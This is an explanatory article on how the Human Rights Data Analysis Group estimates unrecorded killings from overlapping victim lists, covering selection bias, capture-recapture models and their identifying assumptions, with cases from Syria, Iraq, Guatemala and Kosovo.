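# How the Human Rights Data Analysis Group estimates the number of undocumented victims

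## Why do counts of recorded victims mislead?

The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) is a non-profit organisation in San Francisco that applies statistics to records of killings, disappearances and other human rights violations. According to its *About Us* page, it began in 1991, when Patrick Ball started building databases for human rights groups in El Salvador. The work moved to the American Association for the Advancement of Science and then to Benetech, a non-profit technology company, which the group left in 2013. *The Core Team* lists five staff, with the statistician Megan Price as executive director and Ball as director of research. They call the group non-partisan but not neutral, since it takes no side in a war but always sides with human rights.

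Truth commissions, courts and UN bodies ask the group how many people died, when, where, and who killed them. The answers can be important evidence. Ball testified as an expert when a Guatemalan court tried José Efraín Ríos Montt, the country's former military ruler, for genocide. *The Limits of Observation for Understanding Mass Violence* (Price and Ball, 2015) quotes the judges, who wrote that Ball's report showed statistically that the army killed 5.5% of the indigenous people of the Ixil area between April 1982 and July 1983. Such a figure can't be calculated from a list of known victims alone, because in most conflicts a large share of killings go unrecorded.

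Investigators usually have testimony given to a charity or a truth commission, press reports, morgue records and a few videos. Statisticians call such material a convenience sample, although gathering it is often slow and dangerous. The term means data that are neither a complete count nor a random sample, so their relation to the whole is unknown. HRDAG's *Convenience Samples* also includes text messages from disaster areas and the records police officers make in the course of their duties. In a random sample, researchers know each person's chance of selection and can use it to draw conclusions about the population. They can't do this with a convenience sample, because the chance of being recorded is unknown and depends on things like who dared to speak, who owned a telephone and which roads were open.

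The result is selection bias, a systematic difference between records and reality that arises because some events are more likely to be recorded than others. The term is not an accusation against the people who keep the records. According to HRDAG's *Core Concepts*, selection bias most often arises because some victims and witnesses trust the organisation that collects the data and others do not. Danger also matters. *First Things First* (Gohdes and Price, 2013) points out that when violence increases, reported violence can decrease because documenting it becomes riskier.

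### What a comparison of counts assumes

Researchers in the field agree that lists of victims are incomplete. *Big Data, Selection Bias, and the Statistical Patterns of Mortality in Conflict* (Price and Ball, 2014) argues that an incomplete list can even make a trend appear to go in the wrong direction, because the coverage rate, the share of all events of some kind that a list records, can vary. Anyone who compares raw counts between two months, two regions or two perpetrators assumes that the coverage rate is the same for both. Checking that assumption would require the true totals, which are unknown.

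Take some invented figures. Suppose 1,000 people die in March and 1,500 in April. In March the record-keepers learn of 60% of the deaths and write down 600. In April the fighting closes roads and frightens witnesses, coverage drops to 30%, and they write down 450. Killings have risen by half while the records have fallen by a quarter. In symbols, if *N* is the number of killings in a month and *c* the coverage rate, the number of records is *n* = *cN*, and so

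*n*(April) / *n*(March) = [*c*(April) / *c*(March)] × [*N*(April) / *N*(March)]

or, with the figures above, 0.75 = 0.5 × 1.5. The list supplies only the 0.75. Endless pairs of numbers multiply to 0.75, and the records give no ground for choosing among them. Coverage does not have to be high for the comparison to work, only equal: at 10% in both months the list would hold 100 and 150 deaths, and the ratio would be right. But in this example any April rate below 40% makes the rise look like a fall.

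Even a long list of victims can mislead. HRDAG's *Why raw data doesn't support analysis of violence* is a reply to a journalist who wanted the group's records of Syrian deaths for an interactive graphic of the toll over time. The group refused. In the example it gave to explain why, a team documents 100 killings on Thursday, 120 on Friday and 80 on Saturday, which looks like a peak on Friday. If the team worked especially hard on Friday and some members stayed home on Saturday, so that it learned of only half of that day's killings, the true numbers might be 150, 150 and 160. Saturday would then have had the most killings, despite having the fewest on record. HRDAG considers swings in coverage of that size quite ordinary. Large samples are reliable when they are drawn at random, but adding records to a non-random list reduces only random error, not the bias in which killings get recorded.

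The difficulty grows when counts are compared over decades. The Peace Research Institute Oslo keeps a dataset of battle deaths since 1946, from which its compilers concluded that both the number of combat deaths and the risk of dying in battle had declined. Each entry covers one conflict in one year, but Gohdes and Price found that 53.7% of the entries were not based on figures specific to that year. The compilers had taken a total for a longer period and divided it among the years, evenly or with some adjustment. The dataset gives low and high figures for every entry and a best figure for most. Gohdes and Price built 1,000 versions of the dataset by choosing at random among these figures for each entry, then fitted a time trend to each version, leaving out the first years after the Second World War. The trend was not statistically significant in 79.1% of the versions. The test treats the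 available figures as equally credible, which is open to dispute, and the average trend was still slightly downward. Gohdes and Price therefore conclude only that these data cannot establish whether war has become less deadly, not that it is as deadly as ever.

### Four lists from Tartus

Counts mislead most when the share of victims recorded varies with what an analyst wants to compare. Price and Ball focus on one common form, event size bias, which is the tendency for events with many victims to be recorded more often than events with few. A bomb in a market draws several news crews, but when gunmen shoot one man at night and hide the body, his family may be too afraid to tell anyone. If one ethnic group mostly dies in massacres and another in isolated murders, a list will make the first look like the main target, whether or not it was.

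The first case is Tartus, a governorate of Syria where four organisations were listing the dead: the Violations Documentation Centre, the Syria Shuhada website, the Syrian Network for Human Rights and the Syrian Center for Statistics and Research. All four lists peak sharply in May 2013, the month of an alleged massacre in the town of Banias. Three of them contain very few killings before or after it, but in the Violations Documentation Centre's list, killings rose month after month in the year leading up to May. An official with only the other three lists would have taken the massacre for an isolated outbreak in a quiet province, and might have sent aid workers there believing it was safe, or held back help in the months around it.

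Price and Ball do not conclude that the fourth list is correct, because no one knows how many deaths its compilers missed. A small peak in February 2012 could represent as many deaths as the large one in May 2013. Their caution can be taken further, because the rising line might partly reflect a growing network of informants. Monthly totals also don't show how large the earlier events were, so event size bias is a likely but unproven explanation for the gap between the lists. Even so, the case shows that the other three lists' agreement that some months were quiet was very weak evidence that they were.

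### Bombs and single killings in Iraq

Records from Iraq allow a more direct check. Iraq Body Count has compiled violent deaths since the 2003 invasion, mainly from press reports. Ball told the Columbia Journalism Review that it covers market bombs very well, and the magazine added that quiet assassinations get little or no media attention. In 2010 WikiLeaks released the Iraq War Logs, the US military's own incident reports, which made it possible to compare the two sources. Carpenter, Fuller and Roberts (2013), in *WikiLeaks and Iraq Body Count*, drew a systematic random sample of 2,500 fatal incidents from the logs and searched for each in Iraq Body Count. They found likely matches for 94.1% of the events with 20 or more deaths and for 17.4% of the single killings.

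Iraq Body Count had already done a similar exercise and got different figures. Its *Iraq War Logs* (2010) reports two match rates for the logs' civilian deaths. One is for incidents that have their own entry in the database, and the other is for deaths that the staff believe they had already counted, if only as part of a larger total.

| Share of the military logs matched | One death | 20 or more deaths |
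|---|---|---|
| Incidents, Carpenter and colleagues | 17.4% | 94.1% |
| Incidents, Iraq Body Count | 28.5% | 98.3% |
| Deaths, Iraq Body Count | 73.5% | 99.4% |

The two studies' figures for incidents are fairly close. The wide gap is between the figures for incidents and those for deaths, and it comes from entries that group several killings together. For 1 November 2006, for example, the database has a single entry for 35 bodies found across Baghdad, while the military logs have 27 separate reports that also add up to 35. Iraq Body Count treated these as the same deaths. In *Revisiting the analysis of event size bias in the Iraq Body Count*, Ball and Price doubt that the match is so exact. They argue that nobody can confirm or reject it because neither source gives names, and they suspect that Iraq Body Count accepted too many matches and that Carpenter and colleagues probably missed some.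 The Iraq Body Count team disagrees.

If match rates stood in for coverage rates, the figures of Carpenter and colleagues would mean that a large event was over five times as likely to be on the list as a single killing. By Iraq Body Count's figures for deaths, a victim of a large event was only about 1.35 times as likely to be in the total. Many comparisons could still hold despite this smaller distortion. No one in the dispute denies that larger events were more likely to be recorded. Iraq Body Count itself estimates that incidents with one to three deaths accounted for some 10,700 of the 12,400 deaths in the logs' civilian category that it had not already recorded.

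Price and Ball also ran their own test in the 2014 article, counting how many of the top hundred sources had reported each event in the database. Almost no single killing had three or more sources, and nearly a third had just one. They reasoned that a class of events that usually gets one report will include many that get none. Michael Spagat, a professor who works closely with Iraq Body Count, then pointed out that the public database lists only some of the sources for each event, as the project had told HRDAG years before. Ball and Price published a correction with fuller counts. Events with one victim had 2.8 sources on average, those with six to fourteen had 7.6, and those with fifteen or more had 12.5. The incomplete source lists had hidden most of this pattern. However, the fuller counts cover only February of each year from 2007 to 2010. Ball and Price also know of no way to turn a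 number of sources into a probability of being reported, so it remains an inference that events of a kind that gets few reports often get none. The military logs are better evidence because they contain the small killings that the press-based list lacks.

The source counts help to explain why more data can make the recorded pattern of violence less accurate. Journalists follow one another to a story, so an extra newspaper is likely to add another report of the market bomb and nothing about the man shot at night. In another invented example, bombings and single shootings kill 100 people each. One newspaper reports 50 of the bombing deaths and 20 of the shooting deaths. A second paper, which also favors large events, adds 40 bombing deaths and 5 shooting deaths that the first one missed. The combined list grows from 70 deaths to 115, which is closer to the true total of 200, but the share of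 bombing deaths in it rises from 71% to 78%, when the true share is half.

This effect has a limit. Once a list contains nearly every large bombing, further sources can add only smaller events, and the shares begin to recover. The Iraq list was probably near that point for the largest events, and additional press reports of those would mostly make the count look better corroborated than it is. Price and Ball write only that more data perpetuate the bias and in some cases amplify it. In Tartus, however, an additional list exposed the problem. A new source is useful if its compilers reach people whom the others missed, and advanced technology does not guarantee that. Some of the most severely biased datasets that Price and Ball have studied came from wholly or partly automated collection.

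### Who agrees to speak

Politics, like newsworthiness, affects who gets onto a list. Ball saw this in 1996, when he worked with South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated the violence of the apartheid years. In KwaZulu-Natal province, more than 18,000 people had died between 1986 and 1994 in a conflict between the African National Congress and the Inkatha Freedom Party, which represented Zulus. Ball recalls in *Who Is Missing From the Data?* that Inkatha's leaders accused the commission of prejudice and discouraged their followers from giving statements. Near the end of the work, senior commissioners warned them that people who gave no statement could not receive compensation. Inkatha members then came forward, eventually giving over 8,000 statements, more than a third of the commission's total.

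If the database had closed a few weeks earlier, it would have given a very different picture of who suffered in KwaZulu-Natal, even though the violence was the same. The final picture may not be balanced either, because the prospect of payment affects who comes forward. The statements alone cannot show whether a third is too small or too large a share for Inkatha. Members of the smaller Pan-African Congress, whose party never encouraged them to take part, are largely absent from the statements.

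### What the lists can support

The lists are still useful, and Price and Ball want the groups that compile them to continue. A list preserves the names of the dead. It can support an individual case, direct emergency help to a particular place, and give historians the detail they need to interpret any statistics. It also provides a minimum count if someone first removes the duplicates, because several witnesses may report the same death to several organisations. In *Counting Casualties in Syria* (2013), an analysis for the UN human rights office, HRDAG reduced 263,055 usable records from eight sources to 92,901 reported killings. Every missed duplicate counts one death twice, and in the full report of that analysis HRDAG cautioned that its list might slightly overcount the reported killings while probably undercounting the true total.

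Raw counts can support some comparisons when coverage is high enough, as the formula above shows. If a list covers at least 95% of the deaths in every month, the coverage rates cannot differ by much more than 5%, so any larger difference in the records reflects a real difference in deaths. If a list covers at least half of the deaths in every region, uneven coverage can distort a comparison by a factor of two at most, so a region with five times the records of another must have had more killings. The reversals that Price and Ball warn of occur only when the true differences are modest or coverage is very uneven. HRDAG accordingly accepts a complete count as a sound basis for conclusions, on a par with a random sample.

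But someone has to show, with evidence from outside the list, that the count is complete or that coverage nowhere falls below some minimum. Evaluators used such evidence to test the nearly complete register of the dead from the Kosovo war. Most conflicts have no such register, so HRDAG compares several partial lists and estimates the number of unrecorded deaths from the overlaps between them.

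## How can overlapping lists reveal deaths that nobody recorded?

HRDAG estimates unrecorded deaths mainly through multiple systems estimation (MSE), which ecologists call capture-recapture. Ecologists catch some fish, tag them and let them go, then see how many fish in a second catch carry a tag. The smaller the tagged share, the more fish the lake holds beyond those already caught. In the study of killings, a name on one list serves as the tag. According to HRDAG's *Guatemala 1993-1999* (1999), Ball applied the method to killings in Guatemala at the suggestion of the statistician Fritz Scheuren.

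### Matching the records

Finding the overlap requires matching, or deciding which records, within and across lists, describe the same person. In *The Guatemalan Commission for Historical Clarification*, Ball (2000) gives the example of a murdered man, Juan Pérez, whose wife reports his death to one project in 1994, his son to another in 1996 and a neighbour to a third in 1997. Real reports often disagree because witnesses confuse dates and names from Mayan languages are spelled in several ways, so Ball's analysts compared records by hand. They had no time to do this for every victim, so they drew random samples of 1,412, 1,351 and 1,122 named victims from three lists and looked for each one in the other two. As a check, two analysts worked on some of the same records, and they agreed on 88% of the 171 true matches.

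HRDAG now uses software to do most of the comparing. HRDAG's *Multiple Systems Estimation*, a series of posts from 2013, describes the steps. The program picks out pairs of records that might match, such as deaths in the same month or the same province. It measures how similar the records are and classifies each pair as a match or a non-match, with a level of confidence. People then judge a small subset of the pairs, the program updates its rules, and the cycle repeats until they are satisfied with the program's accuracy. Finally, the program groups matching records into clusters, one for each victim. Matching by hand would have been impractical in HRDAG's later work on Colombia, which involved over 12.5 million records from 112 databases, according to Gargiulo's *All is Not Lost with Incomplete Datasets*.

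With two lists, matching errors bias the estimate in a predictable direction. A missed match counts one victim as two people, each appearing on only one list, so the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises. A false match enlarges the overlap and lowers the estimate. Undetected duplicates within a list also raise the estimate, because they inflate the number of victims counted on that list.

### Two lists

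Suppose that *N* people died, that one list names *A* of them and another names *B*, and that *M* people are on both. A death picked at random then has a chance of *A*/*N* of being on the first list, *B*/*N* of being on the second and *M*/*N* of being on both. If the lists are independent, the chance of being on both is the product of the two separate chances:

(*A*/*N*) × (*B*/*N*) = *M*/*N*, and so *N* = *A* × *B* / *M*

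HRDAG's *Multiple Systems Estimation* gives an example in which one list names ten people, another names eight, and two people are on both. The longer list therefore includes a quarter of the people on the shorter one. If it also includes a quarter of all deaths, its ten names imply a total of 40. The lists hold 16 different names, so 24 people are on neither. With an overlap this small, a single matching error changes the estimate greatly. Missing one of the two shared names would raise it to 80, and adding a false match would lower it to about 27.

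The formula rests on four assumptions. The population must be closed, meaning nobody joins or leaves it during the count. Matching between lists must be perfect. Every death must have the same chance of appearing on a given list, though that chance may differ between lists. The lists must also be independent, so that being on one does not change the chance of being on the other. Deaths in a past period form a closed population, since a report collected in 2012 cannot change how many people were killed in 2010. But records of killings rarely meet the assumptions of equal chances and independence.

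### When lists depend on one another

Suppose that 1,000 people died and two lists name 300 each. If the lists are independent, they should share about 90 names, which is 30% of 300, and the formula correctly estimates 1,000 deaths. If dependence between the lists raises the overlap to 150 names, the estimate falls to 600, and if it lowers the overlap to 45, the estimate rises to 2,000. Positive dependence, where being on one list makes being on the other more likely, therefore lowers the estimate, while negative dependence raises it.

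Both positive and negative dependence between lists occur in practice. *Capture-Recapture for Casualty Estimation and Beyond* (Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sadinle, 2019) describes a group documenting deaths in Syria that copied records other groups had published. Copying was a sensible way to build a full list, but it created strong positive dependence. Positive dependence also arose in Guatemala, where political movements organised their members to testify to all three of the projects whose lists Ball used. Negative dependence occurs when witnesses who trust one project avoid another.

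Lum and Ball (2015), in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, measured dependence between lists in five countries where HRDAG had at least three lists. The share of pairs of lists with positive dependence ranged from 68% in Syria to 93% in Kosovo, so an estimate that assumes independence is more likely to be too low than too high. They used these measurements to adjust the Bureau of Justice Statistics' estimate of 7,427 killings by police in the United States for 2003–2009 and 2011, which used only two lists and assumed they were independent. If those lists were as dependent as the ones in the five countries, the total would be about 10,000. This adjustment assumes that the American lists resemble lists from wars and their aftermath, which researchers cannot confirm with only two lists.

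### When some deaths are easier to record

Projects that never share records can still produce dependent lists, because some deaths are easier to record than others. This problem is called capture heterogeneity. For example, if 500 people die in a city and 500 in the countryside, each of two lists might have a 0.8 chance of including any urban death and a 0.2 chance of including any rural one, independently of the other list within each area. Each list would then contain 400 urban and 100 rural deaths, and 320 urban and 20 rural deaths would appear on both. The formula gives 500 × 500 / 340, or about 735 deaths, but the true total is 1,000. The estimate is too low because city deaths are over-represented on both lists, which makes the overlap larger than it would be if the lists were independent overall.

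The remedy is to stratify, or make separate estimates for groups whose members have more similar chances of being recorded. The estimates are 400 × 400 / 320 = 500 for the city and 100 × 100 / 20 = 500 for the countryside, which add up to the correct total of 1,000.

Pooling can also make the estimate too high. If the second list favours the countryside as strongly as the first favours the city, the lists still hold 500 deaths each but share only 160, and the formula gives about 1,560. Unequal capture does not always distort the estimate, however. If the first list favours the city while the second records half of all deaths everywhere, they share 250 and the estimate is exactly 1,000. Manrique-Vallier, Price and Gohdes, in *Multiple Systems Estimation Techniques for Estimating Casualties in Armed Conflicts*, make the same point with one organisation that mostly records people living near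 its headquarters and another that mostly records old people. If age is unrelated to distance from the headquarters, the two-list formula still works. Neither list has to be representative of the dead, so MSE can use convenience samples, but the two-list estimate can be wrong when the lists' biases are related.

Stratification requires analysts to know where each victim died, or who killed them. It also leaves fewer records in each group, so the overlaps become small and the estimates unstable. If analysts redraw the groups after seeing the results, they may choose the division that gives the answer they expected.

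### Three lists or more

Two lists supply three counts: victims on the first only, on the second only, and on both. A third list raises the number to seven, enough to estimate some of the dependence instead of assuming it away. In the usual notation, n₁₁₀ is the number of victims on lists 1 and 2 but not on list 3, and n₀₀₀ is the number on no list, the only one of the eight that nobody can observe. A log-linear model describes the logarithm of the expected number *m* in each combination:

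log mᵢⱼₖ = u + u₁i + u₂j + u₃k + u₁₂ij + u₁₃ik + u₂₃jk

Here *i* is 1 for victims on list 1 and 0 for everyone else, and *j* and *k* do the same for lists 2 and 3. The terms u₁, u₂ and u₃ account for differences in the lists' lengths. The pairwise terms represent dependence between lists. A positive u₁₂, for example, means that lists 1 and 2 share more victims than independent lists would. For victims on no list, *i*, *j* and *k* are all zero and every term except u disappears, so the estimate of n₀₀₀ is e raised to the power u.

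A complete model would also have a three-way term, u₁₂₃ijk. That would make eight unknowns for seven counts, so analysts set it to zero. This is an identifying assumption, a link between recorded and unrecorded victims that the lists cannot test. In plain terms, it requires the dependence between any two lists to be as strong among victims missing from the third list as among victims on it. If all three pairwise terms stay in, the assumption leads directly to a formula:

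n₀₀₀ = (n₁₀₀ × n₀₁₀ × n₀₀₁ × n₁₁₁) / (n₁₁₀ × n₁₀₁ × n₀₁₁)

Analysts may not need all the pairwise terms. Without a three-way term, there are eight possible models: one with no pairwise terms, three with one, three with two and one with all three. The model with no pairwise terms treats the lists as independent. HRDAG's 2013 post omits it and so counts only seven models. The post also writes the equation loosely, putting the other counts on the right-hand side instead of the zeros and ones.

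Adding terms to a model never worsens its fit to the recorded counts, but the extra terms can fit chance variation, which makes the estimate of n₀₀₀ erratic. HRDAG usually chose the model with the lowest Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), equal to *k* log *n* − 2 log *L*, where *k* is the number of terms, *n* the number of observations and *L* the probability of the observed counts under the fitted model. An extra term therefore lowers the BIC only if it reduces −2 log *L* by more than the log *n* it adds. Because the BIC is calculated only from recorded victims, it cannot show which model is right about the unrecorded ones.

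Lum, Price and colleagues (2010) averaged over many models rather than choosing one, giving more weight to the more probable models. They estimated 5,832 killings in the Colombian department of Casanare between 1998 and 2007, with a 95% interval from 3,822 to 9,332. Researchers using latent class models assume that victims belong to hidden groups within which the lists are independent, and infer the groups from how the lists overlap. Manrique-Vallier and colleagues prefer these models for most conflicts because they consider victims' unequal chances of being recorded the main cause of dependence between lists. *A continuous-time Markov chain framework for population size estimation from multi-list data* (2026) presents a model of direct dependence, in which one list can affect another without being affected by it. In simulations, it gave results similar to the log-linear model's when the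 assumptions held.

### The killings in Guatemala

Three projects collected testimony about Guatemala's civil war, which ended in 1996: the Catholic Church's Recovery of Historical Memory project (REMHI), the UN-sponsored Commission for Historical Clarification (CEH), and the International Center for Human Rights Research (CIIDH), which worked with local human rights groups. *Counting the uncounted* (Hjort, 2026) reanalyses Ball's counts of the killings from 1978 onwards that these projects recorded. In the notation below, the three digits stand for REMHI, CEH and CIIDH, in that order.

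| Lists naming the victim | Notation | Killings |
|---|---|---|
| All three | n₁₁₁ | 393 |
| REMHI and CEH | n₁₁₀ | 3,943 |
| REMHI and CIIDH | n₁₀₁ | 634 |
| CEH and CIIDH | n₀₁₁ | 898 |
| REMHI only | n₁₀₀ | 15,955 |
| CEH only | n₀₁₀ | 19,663 |
| CIIDH only | n₀₀₁ | 6,317 |
| Total recorded | | 47,803 |

These figures are estimates that Ball obtained by scaling up the matches in his samples, although Hjort treats them as exact counts. The figure of 393 is the average of three results, 364, 459 and 357, which are based on only 21, 73 and 19 sampled victims respectively.

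A first check is to apply the two-list formula to each pair of lists. Hjort plots the resulting totals without printing them, but calculating them from his counts gives about 120,150 for REMHI and CEH, 158,950 for CEH and CIIDH, and 167,930 for REMHI and CIIDH. Independent lists with equal capture would give similar totals, so at least one of those assumptions fails. There is a known reason to expect negative dependence between REMHI and CIIDH, the pair with the highest total. REMHI took testimony in Catholic communities and CIIDH largely in communities that had supported the guerrillas, and Manrique-Vallier and colleagues report that people who trusted one were less likely to speak to the other.

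Hjort first treated all three lists as independent and got a total of 138,576. This model fits poorly, since it predicts about 224 victims on all three lists instead of 393. He then let two of the eight combinations depart from independence, and the best pair was "CIIDH only" and "all three". This five-parameter model fits the recorded counts well and gives 127,314 killings, with a 95% interval from 124,341 to 130,415. The interval is narrow because it leaves out uncertainty about the model and the scaled-up counts.

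The log-linear model with all three pairwise terms gives a very different answer. By the formula above, n₀₀₀ is about 347,000 and the total is near 395,000. Neither Ball nor Hjort published that figure, which again comes from arithmetic on the pooled national counts. The model reproduces all seven counts perfectly because it has seven terms, and on these counts it would have the best BIC of the eight models by a wide margin.

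The estimates differ because the two models make different assumptions about victims missing from the CIIDH list. Among the victims on that list, CEH also recorded 38% of those REMHI had recorded and 12% of those REMHI had missed. The all-pairs model assumes that the REMHI and CEH lists were just as strongly linked among victims CIIDH missed, while Hjort's model assumes that the two lists were independent among those victims. Hjort's assumption alone gives 15,955 × 19,663 / 3,943, or about 79,600 unrecorded killings, almost exactly his own figure. Applying the link found on the CIIDH list instead multiplies that number by 4.4.

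There are good reasons to distrust the larger figure. It is proportional to the uncertain count of 393, so using the lowest or highest of the three sample results instead would give an unrecorded total of about 315,000 or 405,000. Treating the whole country as one population also exaggerates the link between the lists, because all three projects worked intensively in the Ixil and Rabinal areas. In Ball's regional figures, those areas account for 73% of the victims on all three lists but only 32% of recorded victims. The formula can fail badly even within a region. Applied to Ball's figures for Rabinal alone, it implies over 57,000 unrecorded killings in an area where the 1981 census counted 22,730 people.

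Ball himself stratified. His original estimate, which he made for the truth commission in 1999, divided the country into eleven regions chosen to separate areas with very different coverage. In six of them he used all three lists and a formula that assumes independence but leaves out n₁₁₁:

n₀₀₀ = (n₁₀₀ × n₀₁₀ + n₁₀₀ × n₀₀₁ + n₀₁₀ × n₀₀₁) / (n₁₁₀ + n₁₀₁ + n₀₁₁)

In four regions where CIIDH had done little work, he used the two-list formula. In San Martín Jilotepeque only the CEH had adequate coverage, so he added nothing for unrecorded deaths there, though he thought 2,500 a likely number. His regional estimates added up to 132,174 killings between 1978 and 1996, of which about 84,468 were on none of the lists. The total had a standard error of 6,568, which gives a range of roughly 119,300 to 145,000. By these estimates, the projects had together recorded 64% of the killings in Cahabón, 41%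 in the Ixil area and 31% in the large region covering the rest of the country.

Applying the same formula to the national counts, without dividing them by region, gives about 146,200. Projects that work in different places share fewer victims, as with the invented lists that favoured city and countryside, and when the regions are pooled, this smaller overlap inflates the estimate of unrecorded deaths. Even with stratification, other problems remained. Ball was certain that some witnesses were especially likely to testify more than once, which would make his estimate too low, while missed matches could have raised it by up to about 8%. His total is close to Hjort's, but this is only modest support for either, since both use the same data.

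The truth commission also wanted to know whether the killing had fallen disproportionately on Mayans. *The Statistics of Genocide*, an article by Ball and Price in CHANCE, reports that Mayans' death rates were five to seven times those of non-Mayans in the same regions. Ball and Price argue that MSE was crucial to this comparison because the projects might have recorded a larger share of Mayan victims than of non-Mayan ones. In the original analysis, however, Ball applied each region's overlap rates equally to both groups, so the method could do little to correct for such a difference. His figures for the Ixil area reflect this, with indigenous people's death rate about 6.7 times that of others based on recorded killings and 6.6 times based on estimated killings.

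For the trial of Ríos Montt in 2013, Ball redid the work with a fourth list, from the National Reparation Program, and used partly automated matching and log-linear models. He found that in the Ixil region, the army was five to eight times as likely to kill Mayans as non-Mayans. The difference remained substantial even when he discarded up to half of the records that came from only one source, to allow for false reports. *Lethal during the internal armed conflict in Guatemala (1960–1996)* describes another estimate, by researchers from HRDAG and two other institutions, which adds newly available sources and covers disappearances as well as killings.

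## How far can the estimates be trusted?

Estimates from the pooled Guatemalan counts ranged from about 127,000 to 395,000, depending on what the analyst assumed about victims on no list. HRDAG's 2013 posts on the method gave this problem less weight. They warned that two lists from opposing organisations would give a wrong answer, but said that with three or more lists analysts could model the dependence between lists instead of assuming independence. However, analysts can do this only for dependence among recorded victims. In *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) showed that extra lists only replace the independence assumption with another assumption that the lists cannot test.

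### An assumption about the unrecorded

The lists show how many recorded victims fall into each combination of lists, but not π₀, the chance that a victim is on no list. If *n* is the number of recorded victims, the total is *N* = *n* / (1 − π₀), so 4,400 recorded victims could be 88% of 5,000 deaths or 22% of 20,000. To choose between such totals, an analyst needs an identifying assumption that links the pattern among recorded victims to π₀. Two analysts who describe the recorded victims identically but make different assumptions can reach totals that differ by any amount.

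Analysts who use log-linear models usually assume "no highest-order interaction", which means they set the term for dependence among all the lists together to zero. With two lists, this is plain independence. With three, it is the assumption behind the Guatemalan figure of 395,000. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues relax it by letting the dependence between two lists, measured as an odds ratio, differ between victims on the third list and victims missing from it. If ξ is the odds ratio among victims on the third list divided by the one among victims missing from it, the formula becomes

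n₀₀₀ = (n₁₀₀ × n₀₁₀ × n₀₀₁ × n₁₁₁) / (ξ × n₁₁₀ × n₁₀₁ × n₀₁₁)

Every value of ξ fits the seven recorded counts perfectly. The usual assumption is that ξ equals 1. Compared with that, a ξ of 2 halves the estimated number of unrecorded victims, and a ξ of 0.5 doubles it. Hjort's lower estimate for Guatemala corresponds to a ξ of about 4.4.

With four lists, the assumption concerns ratios of odds ratios, and few people could say whether it is plausible for a particular war. More lists can therefore make the assumption harder to defend. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues conclude that analysts should justify their assumption based on how the data were collected, and give no estimate if they cannot.

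Estimates of the number of people killed in Kosovo between March and June 1999, during the war between NATO and Yugoslavia, show how much the result can depend on the model's assumptions. The estimates used four lists of victims. Three came from interviews with refugees by the American Bar Association, Human Rights Watch and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), and the fourth from exhumation reports. Together the lists named 4,400 people. Assuming no highest-order interaction among the four lists gave 16,941 deaths, with a 95% interval from 5,304 to 28,579. Assuming that the Bar Association's and Human Rights Watch's lists were independent of each other gave 9,691, with an interval from 8,074 to 11,308. Both models fit the recorded counts equally well.

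The lower figure comes from the two-list formula. The Bar Association named 1,528 victims and Human Rights Watch 685, with 108 on both lists, and 1,528 × 685 / 108 is about 9,691. The case for treating the lists as independent is that both groups interviewed across similar areas and made no overt effort to seek out or avoid each other's witnesses. But Human Rights Watch chose where to work partly from reports of abuses, which could have led it to the same victims. If the odds of being on the Bar Association's list were 10% lower for victims missing from Human Rights Watch's list than for victims on it, the total would be 10,534. If they were 30% lower, the total would be 12,942, and they would have to be about 49% lower for it to reach 16,941.

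The estimate also depends on which pair of lists is used. The same formula gives only about 5,500 to 7,200 deaths for the other five pairs. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues had a reason for their choice, but several estimates near 10,000 had already been published when they made it.

### The check in Kosovo

HRDAG's original 2002 study of these lists also assumed no highest-order interaction. It estimated that 10,356 Kosovar Albanian civilians were killed between March and June 1999, with a 95% interval from 9,002 to 12,122. This is much lower than 16,941, presumably because the analysts stratified the data and used simpler models. Critics of the 2002 estimate doubted that more than half of the dead could be missing from such extensive records, and defence lawyers at the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal called it unscientific.

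A far more complete record, the Kosovo Memory Book, later made it possible to check the estimate. The Humanitarian Law Centre in Belgrade and its partner in Kosovo compiled this register of everyone who died or disappeared because of the war between 1998 and 2000. In *Evaluation of the Database of the Kosovo Memory Book*, Krüger and Ball (2014) compared the register with ten other databases, several of which the Centre had never been able to use. Software could not match the records reliably because the other databases held much less detail, so analysts checked the unmatched names by hand. They sent samples of the names they still could not match to the Centre's staff, who found nearly all of them in the register. Krüger and Ball considered it very unlikely that the register lacked more than "a few tens" of deaths.

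The Centre also commissioned an evaluation from Spagat, who had earlier pointed out the error in HRDAG's Iraq source counts. In *A Triumph of Remembering*, Spagat (2014) agreed that the register was nearly complete. He relied partly on its agreement with the 2002 estimate, so that part of his argument cannot also be used to show that the estimate is right. The search through other databases is better evidence because it does not use the estimate. However, Ball worked on both the search and the estimate, and the Centre helped to check its own register.

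Spagat matched the periods covered by the register, the 2002 estimate and a household survey that Spiegel and Salama published in 2000. The figure below for Albanian civilians comes from Krüger and Ball.

| Source | Period | Deaths included | Number (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRDAG's estimate | March–June 1999 | Albanian civilians | 10,356 (9,002–12,122) |
| Memory Book | March–June 1999 | All violent deaths, fighters included | 9,790 |
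| Memory Book | 1998–2000 | Albanian civilians | 8,661 |
| Household survey | January 1998–September 1999 | Deaths from war-related injuries | 12,010 (5,500–18,300) |
| Memory Book | January 1998–September 1999 | All violent deaths, fighters included | 12,965 |

The register's count of 9,790 violent deaths is well inside HRDAG's interval and only about 5% below its estimate. HRDAG's supporters can fairly cite this comparison, which confirms that the 4,400 documented deaths were far from the full toll. The survey is also consistent with HRDAG's estimate, but the survey's interval is so wide that almost any serious estimate would have fit.

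The match is worse for civilians. The register contains 8,661 Albanian civilians for all three years, which is below the lower end of HRDAG's interval for three months. If the estimate covered only civilians, as HRDAG says, it was too high by at least 1,700. One possible reason is that the early lists recorded fighters as civilians, as Krüger and Ball say some sources may have done. In that case the estimate was roughly right for the number of Albanians killed, but not all of them were civilians. Spagat suggests another reason, that the early lists included false reports. The Centre had rejected 3,258 reported deaths, many of people it later found alive, and each false record can add more than one death to an estimate.

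The estimates for individual regions were also less accurate than the total. HRDAG's figure was 25% above the register's in the north and 37% above it in the south, but 13% below it in the west. As a result, HRDAG estimated the most deaths in the north, while the register shows more deaths in the west than in the north. Spagat calls the regional figures fairly consistent, allowing for random error, but comparing regions is one of the main reasons to prefer an estimate to a raw count.

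He was more critical of the timing. HRDAG's estimates were too high early in the period and too low later, a pattern he thought unlikely to be random and more likely to come from faults in the original lists. Timing mattered here because, according to *How many Peruvians have died* (Ball, Asher and colleagues, 2003), the Kosovo study used patterns over time and place to reject the idea that NATO or the Albanian guerrillas had caused the violence.

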